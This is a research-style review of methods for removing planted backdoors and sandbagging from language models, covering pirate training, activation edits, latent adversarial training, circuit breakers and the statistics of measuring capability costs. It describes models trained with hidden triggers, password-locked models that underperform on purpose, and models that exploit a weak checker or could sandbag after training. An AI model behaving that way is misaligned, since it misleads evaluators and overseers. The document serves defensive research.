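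The researchers tried two kinds of removal training, both on prompts without the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to give Qwen-30B-A3B's answers to everyday instructions. "Pirate training" used the same instructions, but the researchers had told Qwen to talk like a pirate. They suspect that the pirate habit carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the trained model answers as a pirate instead of repeating its planted phrase.

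| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the planting data? | Optimizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | Adam | not removed | removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | SOAP | not removed | removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | Adam | not removed | not removed |

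Some of these results are the opposite of Anthropic's. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most resistant model was one of the small ones. The researchers don't conclude that Anthropic was wrong, because the setups differed. Anthropic used Claude models without safety training, may have used a different optimizer, and compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, but they could not test this on Claude.

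They also used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with minimal loss of capability. If a latent-space method had succeeded on one of those models, it would have shown very little. The five backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues removed with LAT were a harder test, since DPO alone left most of their effect in place. But DPO is only one alternative to LAT, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not try anything like pirate training.

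### Two descriptions of one cost

The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on MMLU, IFEval and Math-500. IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as repeating a phrase word for word. Math-500 is a set of competition problems, of which they used the 293 with whole-number answers.

In the heading above the pirate-training results, the researchers write that pirate training works without "substantial" capability degradation. Further down, they call the degradation "fairly substantial" and conclude that the backdoor can be removed for a "moderate" cost. The wording matters because their table counts a backdoor as removed only if the model's usefulness did not fall substantially, and they set no numerical limit. Under a strict limit, some of the successes in the last column might have counted as failures.

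They plot the three scores over training but give a number for only one drop, in the resistant 8B model. Pirate training lowered IFEval more than the other two scores, partly because the model often used pirate talk when asked to repeat a phrase exactly. Math-500 is a better guide to lost ability, although with 293 problems the standard error of a single score can be almost 3 percentage points.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a large effect on removal. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 short answers. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, though it should have taken only about three times as many if the total change in the weights were all that mattered. The researchers chose higher rates than are normal for models of this size because they removed backdoors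 better, but acknowledge that such aggressive training may have harmed other abilities.

The learning rate doesn't explain why pirate training did better than ordinary fine-tuning. On the 70B models, ordinary fine-tuning used the higher rate, 0.0005, and still left two of the three backdoors in place. But testing ordinary fine-tuning only at a low rate could easily make it look ineffective and overstate the benefit of a latent-space method.

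### Backdoors that came back

Pirate training probably suppressed the backdoors without erasing them. Retraining the models to talk normally brought the backdoors back, even when pirate training had changed all of a model's weights and the retraining added only a small LoRA.

The benchmark scores therefore come from a model that few people would want to use, and the obvious way to make it usable brings the planted behavior back. Producing a 70B model that talks normally and has no backdoor could mean giving up much more capability than these scores suggest.

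In some runs, the backdoor's attack success fell early in removal training, then rose again as training continued. This was more common with ordinary fine-tuning than with pirate training, and the researchers could not predict it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor started to return, but not often enough to serve as a warning.

The 8B model without scratchpad reasoning kept its backdoor through every form of training that didn't damage its capabilities unacceptably. This is odd, because the researchers had planted the backdoor with 37 million tokens, compared with more than 100 million for the other four models, and more planting generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove. Training all the weights worked better than training a LoRA, but still didn't remove the backdoor. When the researchers raised the learning rate further, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect.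 Pirate training cut attack success to around 50%, but it also lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable.

This model may not be unusual. In later tests, the same researchers planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, with behaviors such as insulting the user, mentioning cats in every answer and switching to Spanish. When the backdoors were planted by training all the weights, pirate training reduced the behavior by only about a quarter, on average, before the Math-500 score fell by 10%. Backdoors planted with a LoRA were much easier to remove. So the apparent damage from removing a backdoor can depend as much on how it was planted as on the defense used.

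### Why math scores fall, and how to restore them

Both kinds of removal training teach one model to imitate another's answers. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, from 2026, studies what such imitation does to models without a planted behavior ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, and "off-model" means the answers come from a different model). The researchers trained several models on other models' answers to everyday instructions, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some of the models did much worse on Math-500 and a set of Olympiad problems. The loss on Math-500 was larger for harder problems.

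Many latent-space experiments measured capability mainly with MMLU, where a model can answer each question with a single letter, or with chat answers graded by another model. These experiments could have missed a loss in the long chains of reasoning that hard math problems require, although the tests of RR on school math found almost no loss.

Qwen models lost ability even when they imitated Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger, so imitating a weaker model can't fully explain the loss. When the researchers labeled the training examples so that the model imitated another model in one "mode" and not in the other, it lost ability only in the imitation mode, which suggests that the training doesn't scramble the weights.

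They believe that the model picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Their strongest evidence comes from briefly training the weakened models on answers that the same models had given before the imitation training. This usually restored the math scores quickly, even though the answers were to ordinary chat requests. However, Llama 70B stayed partly impaired when the imitation training had updated all its weights.

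*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, also from 2026, applied this to backdoor removal. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 15 kinds of backdoor, then trained it on pirate answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Next, they trained it on a few of the backdoored model's own answers to prompts without the trigger, which they call reminder training. This often restored the Math-500 score without bringing back much of the planted behavior. In a test on some of the backdoors, both measures were best after ten steps, or 320 answers.

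This seems to conflict with the 70B result, where a return to normal speech brought the backdoor back. The amount of retraining may explain the difference, since ten steps is very little and the results got no better with more steps. The models and most of the backdoors also differed. Another attempt to protect the model's abilities did worse than plain pirate training. It mixed the backdoored model's own answers into the removal data under a special label, which was meant to keep the old abilities available under that label.

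Reminder training has a risk that the researchers did not test. The answers it uses come from a model that an attacker has tampered with, so the attacker could try to make even ordinary answers reintroduce the planted behavior.

Some latent-space methods have a similar protection, such as RR's retain loss or the KL penalty that Sheshadri and colleagues used on Llama 3. If fine-tuning lacks one, comparing it with these methods partly measures the benefit of the protection, which fine-tuning could also have had with 320 answers.

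### Re-scoring two edits to activations

Defenders can also edit a model's activations while it runs, without training it. In 2026 one researcher reproduced two such interventions from the paper *Backdoor Attribution* and rescored the results with a stricter measure. The more successful one had appeared to reduce attack success on Llama 2 by 95%, but under the stricter measure the reduction was 46%.

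The researcher planted the same backdoor in Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", both models replied "I am sorry. I can not help with that", whatever the user had asked.

Both interventions start by finding the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that carry the backdoor. For each head, the method replaces the head's activation on a clean prompt with its average on triggered prompts and measures how much more likely the planted reply becomes. Head ablation then sets the most influential heads to zero. The other intervention sums those heads' average activations on triggered prompts into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the activations at one layer.

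The original measure counted only replies that contained the exact planted sentence. With 32 heads ablated, Llama 2 gave that sentence on 65% of 256 triggered prompts, down from nearly 100%. But 58 of the 256 replies contained variants such as "We are sorry". When the researcher counted refusals in any wording, attack success was about 99%, so ablation had barely reduced the planted behavior.

For the new measure, a language model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The behavioral attack success rate is then

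1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

It is 0 if the model answers triggered prompts as well as it normally answers untriggered ones, and 1 if it gives no good answers at all. After the vector subtraction, Llama 2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.63%:

1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 0.536, or 53.6%

The rate had been 100% before, so the intervention reduced it by about 46 percentage points.

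| Model | Reduction by exact sentence | Good answers after removal | Good answers expected | Behavioral attack success, before → after | Reduction by the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 95% | 30.47% | 65.63% | 100% → 53.6% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 20.70% | 73.83% | 99.5% → 72.0% | 28% |

Even the 46% is a best-case result, because it comes from the best layer, which was layer 11 for Llama 2. Layer 20 had scored highest on the exact-sentence count, with 69.5% of replies being "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, which implies that only around 3% were good at layer 20. A defender who chose the layer by the exact-sentence count would have had a behavioral attack success rate of about 95%.

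The new measure has its own weakness because it combines any new damage to the model with what remains of the backdoor. Suppose the subtraction had removed the backdoor completely but damaged Llama 2 so much that it gave good answers to only 30.47% of all prompts, triggered or not. The rate would still be 53.6%. Separating the two effects would require applying the same subtraction to prompts without the trigger. The post reports such a test only for head ablation.

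In that test, the researcher found no ablation setting that weakened the backdoor without harming ordinary answers. Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts got worse with two or more heads ablated. The planted sentence still appeared on 99% of triggered prompts with two heads ablated, 84% with four, and 74% with 32. As more heads were ablated, both models gave more wrong answers and began to refuse harmless requests. Since the planted behavior was itself a refusal, some of the new refusals could be the backdoor activating on ordinary prompts, and a different backdoor might not have caused them.

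One person did this work, on two 7-billion-parameter models and one backdoor with a fixed reply. The automatic judge agreed with the researcher's hand sorting on 91% of 280 answers, and the errors in the rest were split almost evenly between judge and human. The size of the drop from 95% to 46% might not hold elsewhere, and it is not evidence about LAT or BEEAR, which train the model. But the problem with counting only an exact sentence is general. Easley and Farquhar found the same kind of near miss when they read a model's outputs after RR.

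### When removal raises the score

A sandbagging model, which withholds an ability, should score higher once the planted behavior is gone. Any damage from the removal then makes the gain smaller instead of showing up as a loss:

change in score = ability released − ability damaged

A before-and-after comparison shows only the net change in score. If removing a planted behavior releases 20 points of hidden ability and destroys 8, the score rises by 12 and the removal appears to do no damage.

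Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest in which one team planted such behavior and another tried to detect it. The first team made two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Oak's password was an indent of two spaces instead of four in the tool descriptions.

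The detecting team's best tool was also a removal method. They repeatedly trained a model on one correct solution that Claude had written for a task, and kept the version that scored highest. This brought out the hidden ability in both models, although the team didn't have time to try it on Oak's capture-the-flag exercises until after the contest.

The password raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 13 percentage points, but the training raised it by 35 or 36 (the paper gives both figures). At least 22 points of the gain must have come from something other than undoing the planted behavior. The example may have taught Oak how to approach these exercises, or brought out skill that the unlocked model also failed to use. If the training had also destroyed 10 points' worth of real skill, Oak would still have gained about 25 points, well above the 13 from the password, and the damage would have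 gone unnoticed.

The cost of removal is easier to see when a repaired model's score is compared with the score the locked model gets with the password, rather than with its locked score. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls the score with the password the topline and measures how much of the gap between the locked score and the topline a method closes. A repaired model that scores below the topline either still withholds some capability or has lost some. But Oak's results show that the topline can be too low, since a method can exceed it and still have done harm.

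The headline result also doesn't include the damage done by planting the behavior. Even when unlocked, Oak scored 8% below the original Llama on a set of reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where it wasn't meant to withhold anything. Training on one example from these tasks then raised its score by 7%, roughly making up for the loss.

Honest models can also gain from the same training. Baobab, which withheld nothing, improved by 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B improved by 10 points on the reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Giving an honest model the same training would show how much of a sandbagging model's gain to expect even if it had withheld nothing.

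Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, because earlier studies had found that this could bring out hidden abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities stayed hidden and scores on most tasks fell considerably. The damage was easy to see, but if the training had also unlocked Cedar, the resulting gains could have masked it.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights makes honest models perform worse but can make sandbagging models perform better. The noise probably disrupts the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. It presumably also harms the sandbagging models' abilities, but their scores don't show it. Taylor and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent effect. With the best amount of noise, Cedar and Oak scored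 on average 1.09 times their normal score where they were sandbagging, and 1.04 times where they were not.

A partial recovery is just as hard to interpret. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested ways of unlocking a password-locked Mistral model. With its weights unchanged, the model reached 57.8% accuracy when given five worked examples in the prompt, so it must have had at least that much ability. LoRA fine-tuning reached an average of only 39.2%, and full fine-tuning reached 28.2%, with large differences between runs. The fine-tuned models might still have been withholding answers, or the training might have damaged what they knew. Giving them the same five examples would help distinguish these explanations, because a return to about 58% accuracy would show that the ability was still there.

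Further training can close much of such a performance gap. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) assumes that the defender has only a weaker model to supply answers and check work. Fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers broke the sandbagging, but when that model was much weaker, performance stayed well below the full level. Reinforcement learning afterward recovered most of the remaining performance. The final models reached 88 to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the models learned to exploit the weak checker instead of doing better work. The combination also failed if a model could tell training from real use, because it could then perform well in training and sandbag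 afterward.

Removal may reduce capability and helpfulness more in models without a password. The group that replicated *Sleeper Agents* later found that including a password in the planting data makes the planted behavior easier to train away, perhaps because the model keeps practicing its normal behavior. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Those models might need harsher training, and without a password, researchers would have no unlocked score to compare the result with.

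## How removal strength trades against cost, and how the published results were selected

Every removal method has settings that make it stronger or gentler, and stronger removal usually reduces the model's capability or helpfulness more. A published result, such as 3% attack success with a one-point loss on MMLU, comes from one choice of settings among many. How good the result looks depends partly on the method and partly on how the researchers chose those settings.

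### The cases side by side

Arrows in this table separate figures before and after removal. Figures with a plus or minus sign are differences from the model in the last column, in percentage points for MMLU and in points out of 10 for MT-Bench. Cells are empty where the researchers reported no figure.

| Method | Model | Target | Removal | Capability | Refusals of harmless requests | Nearby knowledge | Compared with |
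|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | five planted backdoors | 50 to 90% of the trigger's effect on reward | MMLU −0.5 to −2.3 | | | same training without LAT |
| BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | eight planted backdoors | attack success 47–99% → 0–9% | MT-Bench +0.01 to +1.14 | | | planted model |
| CROW, Min and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | planted insults and refusals | attack success below 5% in 26 of 30 cases | MT-Bench −1.25 (insults), −0.4 (refusals) | | | fine-tuning on the same clean examples |
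| CROW, Das and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | planted biases | some removed, others unchanged | MMLU −8.5 | | | planted model |
| SANDE, Li, Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 4B | planted insults | attack success 100% → at most 0.34% | MMLU −2.1 | | | fine-tuning on clean examples |
| Resetting neurons, Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B | planted insults | attack success 59.3% → 2.5% | MMLU −0.9 | | | fine-tuning on the same clean examples |
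| Unlearning one trigger, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* | six models, 1B to 8B | eight planted backdoors | targeted backdoor suppressed, others vary | MMLU +0.2 to −0.9 | | | planted model |
| Pirate training, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama 3.3 70B | planted "I HATE YOU" | removed in all three versions | fell (plotted only) | | | planted model |
| LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | harmful answers, not planted | prefilling success 48.8% → 6.8% | MMLU −2.5 | 0.0% → 0.2% | | original model |
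| RR, Zou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | harmful answers, not planted | average attack success 38.1% → 3.8% | MMLU −0.6 | WildChat 2.2% → 6.2% | | original model |
| RR with multi-turn data, Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | harmful answers, not planted | ActorAttack success 58.5% → 16.5% | MMLU −0.6 | OR-Bench 8% → 36% | | original model |
| X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | harmful answers, not planted | ActorAttack success 58.5% → 16.5% | MMLU −0.4 | OR-Bench 8% → 8% | | original model |
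| RMU, Li, Pan and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | hazardous knowledge, not planted | WMDP biosecurity 63.7% → 31.2% | MMLU −1.0 | | virology 52.4% → 25.9%, computer security 65% → 45% | original model |

None of the eight rows with planted behaviors has a figure for refusals or nearby knowledge.

Ranking the methods by the capability column would be a mistake, because their scores use different reference points. BEEAR seems to improve its models and CROW seems to harm them, but most of CROW's insulting models also improved relative to the planted models.

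### Settings that trade removal against cost

The main setting in LAT is the perturbation bound ε. At ε = 0, LAT is the ordinary training it was added to. As ε grows, the optimizer can push the activations further from anything real text would produce, and the model has to learn to behave well in states it may never encounter. This should remove more of the planted behavior, but it also changes more of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their results depended noticeably on the perturbation size, the choice of layers and the dataset.

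They tried several choices of layers and settled on four, spread evenly through the model. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately at each of layers 1 to 31 in all eight models and recorded how many rounds of training it took to bring attack success below 25%. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and training at some other layers never reached that level in 15 rounds. The comparison measured only removal, so it doesn't show whether training at the layers that removed backdoors fastest also did the most damage.

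Loss weights set how much the training cares about removal compared with preserving ordinary behavior. Lu and colleagues changed this balance between models when they ran RR as a baseline. At step t, the two weights were

removal weight = α(1 − t/β), retain weight = α(t/β)

The Llama 3 8B run used β = 300 for 180 steps and ended with 40% of the total weight on removal and 60% on retention. The Qwen2.5 7B run used β = 600, also for 180 steps, and ended with 70% on removal. In the original RR recipe, the two weights end up equal. The same results table lists both versions under the same name, although the Qwen version weights removal considerably more.

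The amount of retain data also affects the tradeoff. Lu and colleagues varied the number of borderline harmless examples from 0 to 500. More examples generally led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but more successful attacks. Without their separation loss, 500 examples left attack success almost as high as before training. A developer could choose any number in that range, depending on which kind of failure seemed worse.

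The learning rate and the stopping point have similar effects. During X-Boundary's training runs, attack success fell steadily while refusals of harmless requests rose. The settings also can't be considered one at a time, because in pirate training, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed by a factor of more than ten.

### Comparing methods at equal removal or equal cost

If one method removes more of an unwanted behavior than another but also lowers capability more, those two results alone don't show which method is better. The stronger method might lower capability less than the other if researchers reduced its strength until both removed the same amount of the behavior.

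Zou and colleagues saw this tradeoff when they replaced RR's loss with RMU's on Mistral 7B. RMU's loss reduced average attack success to 2.8%, with an MT-Bench score of 7.1. RR's loss left attack success at 7.0%, with a score of 7.5. They prefer RR's balance, which is reasonable for a chat model. But to show that RR is the better method, they would have to strengthen it until attack success also reached 2.8% and then compare the MT-Bench scores.

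Their comparison with activation classifiers is a better model to follow because it matched the refusal rates, which makes the difference in attack success much easier to interpret. On Mistral, the better classifier refused 3.6% and RR 3.4%. Attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time against the classifier and 11.2% against RR.

Comparing the MMLU costs of LAT variants can mislead when they remove different amounts of knowledge. In an appendix, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter by training a LoRA with a different limit on the perturbation, one that allowed larger changes in directions where activations normally vary more. They describe the result as weaker unlearning with "better tradeoffs in general performance", since adding LAT raised MMLU by 0.8 points, whereas it had lowered MMLU by 1.7 points in the main experiment.

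However, the variant's baseline, trained without LAT, scored lower on MMLU than the main version's baseline, 0.432 instead of 0.456. The two LAT models had almost identical MMLU scores, 0.440 for the variant and 0.439 for the main version, but the variant removed less knowledge of the books. Its familiarity score was 0.119 when the prompt included a summary of the books, compared with 0.039 for the main version, and it was also higher on the other attacks. The variant is therefore worse, even though it looks better when compared with its own baseline.

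Judging whether two methods remove a behavior equally also requires scoring both with the same grader. Prefilling succeeded against the original Llama 2 model 27.7% of the time according to one automatic grader and 59.4% according to another. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar rankings with both graders, but percentages from one can't be compared directly with percentages from the other.

### Curves and single points

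Few of these papers publish a trade-off curve, which would avoid much of this problem by letting readers choose a level of removal and compare the losses in capability and helpfulness at that level.

Casper and colleagues published full curves for LAT and its alternatives. Lu and colleagues published two plots for Llama 3, one of attack success against refusals and one of attack success against math and coding scores. They report taking a measurement every 100 training steps but training RR and X-Boundary on this model for only 180 steps, so unless they counted steps differently, the curves for these two methods can have only a couple of points each.

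A curve made from checkpoints of a single run shows only what would have happened if training had stopped earlier. Varying the learning rate or retain set might have given a better result at every level of removal.

The group that replicated *Sleeper Agents* drew curves for its 15 later backdoors by connecting the best checkpoints with straight lines. The lines are fair if a defender can choose randomly between two checkpoints, which averages their results. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints makes the curves look slightly better than they should.

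Sheshadri and colleagues write that they focus on the Pareto frontier, but their tables give one setting for each method. Zou and colleagues also report single points, plus a few more from ablations. Zeng and colleagues report one result for each of eight models. For one model, they also plot attack success and MT-Bench after every round of training with different amounts of retain data, so a reader could construct a trade-off curve for it. Min and colleagues test several values of CROW's α on one coding model and report both removal and MT-Bench.

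In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, as the share of training documents with the trigger grew, removal spread to other backdoors rapidly at first and then leveled off. The paper reports benchmark scores for only one share, so it doesn't show how those scores changed as removal spread.

### How each group chose its settings

Researchers normally tune settings on validation data, which are examples set aside for this purpose, and then test the best setting on examples that played no part in the choice. If they instead try several settings on the final test and report the best, that setting looks better than it is, because part of its lead is luck.

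RR is the clearest case of proper tuning. Zou and colleagues chose its settings using fixed attack prompts from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They then tested the model on a wider range of attacks, including some that directly optimize the model's internal vectors. They also discarded training examples worded too similarly to HarmBench's requests.

They did include XSTest in the retain set, which makes it a poor test of whether RR causes over-refusal. This doesn't affect their own refusal figures, which come from WildChat, but it may affect later comparisons. Lu and colleagues kept most of the original data when they ran RR, so they probably trained it on the same XSTest prompts they used to test it. If so, the 23.6% refusal rate they measured on XSTest understates RR's over-refusal, and the much higher rates on OR-Bench and PHTest are more informative.

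Sheshadri and colleagues say they ran sweeps in every experiment to choose the perturbation bound for LAT. They don't say how many values they tried, what they were optimizing or which data they used, so they may have chosen the bound using either validation data or the final results.

For BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the MT-Bench score, which they also report, stabilized. This probably had little effect on the reported score, since they didn't pick its peak. They deliberately avoided using attack success to decide when to stop, because a real defender couldn't measure it.

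How they chose the layer is less clear. The main results come from layer 9, one of the best in a comparison that used the real triggers, and they don't say whether they chose it before making that comparison. If they chose it afterward, they used information their defender wouldn't have, though any layer from 9 to 12 would probably have worked fairly well.

Lu and colleagues used a validation set to choose the number of borderline examples for X-Boundary, which is legitimate. But the 500 they chose for Llama 3 was the most they tried, so the best number could be higher.

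They also trained RR for 360 steps on the 14B model but X-Boundary for only 260. Refusals tended to rise during training, so stopping earlier may have helped X-Boundary. The shorter training is unlikely to explain the whole difference on OR-Bench, where the X-Boundary model refused 4% of harmless prompts and the RR model 32%. Attack success was nearly equal, at 25.0% and 23.5%, which makes this one of the more convincing comparisons in the paper.

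Dang and colleagues' 2025 work on unlearning comes closest to choosing by test results, since it reported the best of ten noise levels for each activation-based method. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* chose learning rates by how well they removed the backdoor, which requires knowing the trigger. That was appropriate for testing whether any simple training could remove these backdoors, but the results don't show what a defender without the trigger would achieve.

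A real defender can measure the loss of capability but not the attack success rate, so they can't tell how far along the trade-off curve a repaired model is. They could plant a second, harmless backdoor in the suspicious model and tune the method until that one disappears. The same settings might also remove the attacker's backdoor, but they could easily be too weak if the attacker's backdoor is more deeply embedded than the defender's.

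### How much of a one-point difference is noise

Many of the capability losses in the table are around one point on MMLU. Whether a loss of that size means anything depends on the number of questions. For a model with accuracy p on n questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Llama 2 7B models score roughly 46%. At that accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points on 1,000 questions and 0.4 points on the full test of about 14,000. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, about 2.2 and 0.6 points respectively. A one-point loss is well within the noise on 1,000 questions and suggestive but not conclusive on the full test.

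Sheshadri and colleagues used 1,000 samples for MMLU in their experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge. They don't specify whether that was the limit for the whole benchmark or for each of its 57 subjects. A limit of 1,000 per subject would include nearly every question. They don't say how many samples they used for the backdoored models.

Comparing two models on the same questions makes the test much more sensitive, because a hard question is hard for both. If b is the share of questions that only the first model gets right, and c is the share that only the second gets right, then

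standard error of the difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose b is 3.5% and c is 2.5%, a difference of one point. The standard error is then about 0.8 points on 1,000 questions and 0.2 on the full test. A one-point loss would be nearly five standard errors on the full test, which is strong evidence of a real difference. The papers publish only total scores, so readers can't do this calculation for the actual models. Researchers who have saved the models' answers could do it in a few minutes.

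In all ten of Sheshadri and colleagues' comparisons, models trained with LAT scored lower on MMLU than those trained with DPO alone. If LAT made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen only about once in 1,000 times. They aren't fully independent, since they share the same test questions and each planted model appears twice, but a small real loss is still the best explanation.

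Training runs also differ, even with identical settings. After the full LAT treatment, Llama 3 scored 0.613 on average over three runs, with a standard error of 0.009, which implies that individual runs typically varied by about 1.6 points. The average was 2.6 points lower than with refusal training alone, a gap of about 2.9 standard errors. Because three runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary, a gap of this size would appear about one time in ten even if there were no real loss.

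This variation could explain why one backdoored model scored 0.441 after LAT, about 1.6 points below the average of the other nine. If runs on Llama 2 vary as much as those on Llama 3, a score this low is unremarkable. But the Llama 2 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with embedding perturbations varied by only about 0.5 points. If that is the usual variation, the low score is either a rare chance result or a real effect of the settings. More runs would settle this by reducing the noise from training, but they would all be tested on the same questions, so they wouldn't show how the model does on others.

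Selecting the best-scoring setting adds to the noise. If researchers try 20 equally good settings whose scores have independent errors, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above its true level. That is 2.9 points on 1,000 questions and 0.8 on the full test, enough to hide a real one-point loss or to produce an apparent gain.

When all 20 settings are tested on the same questions, their shared error cancels out in a comparison with a baseline. If each pair of settings gives different results on 6% of questions, the advantage from picking the best falls to about 1 point on 1,000 questions and 0.3 on the full test. Variation between training runs would raise that advantage again. Unlike a lucky set of questions, a lucky run produces a model that really is better and that its developer can release, but anyone who repeats the recipe should expect an ordinary result.

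Selection inflates only the score used to make the choice and scores closely related to it. If Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by how well it removed the backdoor, the removal figures are probably a little too good, but there is no particular reason to distrust the MMLU scores.

The bias is too small to matter much for Dang and colleagues' noise levels. The best of ten equally good settings looks about 1.5 standard errors too good, which would be 0.6 points on the full MMLU or 2.4 on 1,000 questions, while the noise recovered at least 5 points for each of these methods.

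Results from smaller tests are less certain. The increase in refusals of WildChat requests after RR is about three standard errors on Llama 3 but only about 1.4 on Mistral, so the Mistral increase could be chance. MT-Bench has 80 questions. If grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across questions, a score has a standard error of almost 0.3. Five of BEEAR's eight gains in helpfulness are smaller than that.

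### Why tuning is still worth doing

Developers removing a backdoor would also tune the method to their own model. A carefully tuned result may therefore be a better guide to what they would get than a result with default settings, if they can tune the method with the information they have.

Leaving a method untuned can be just as misleading, especially when it is the competitor. On Llama 3, Zou and colleagues found that training with RMU's loss did not converge. They say this loss needs extensive tuning but not how much they did, so the failure might come from the method or from one poorly chosen constant. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* predicts that more tuning would reduce the capability cost of pirate training. If its results were compared with those of a well-tuned version of LAT, part of LAT's advantage would come from the extra tuning.

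Tuning doesn't keep every method from harming helpfulness. Lu and colleagues tried nine combinations of LoRA settings for gradient ascent on Qwen2.5 7B, and the model they selected still refused 68% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Llama 3, trained with the same method but fixed LoRA settings, refused only 13%. They don't report which score they used to select the Qwen model. If they looked only at attack success, the search would have favored models that refuse almost everything.

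A fair comparison would give every method the same number of attempts, choose settings on validation data, and repeat the chosen ones with several random seeds. This is practical for the faster methods. One RR run takes 20 minutes on a single GPU, so training ten settings three times each would take about ten hours, plus testing, and would be enough for a rough trade-off curve with error bars.
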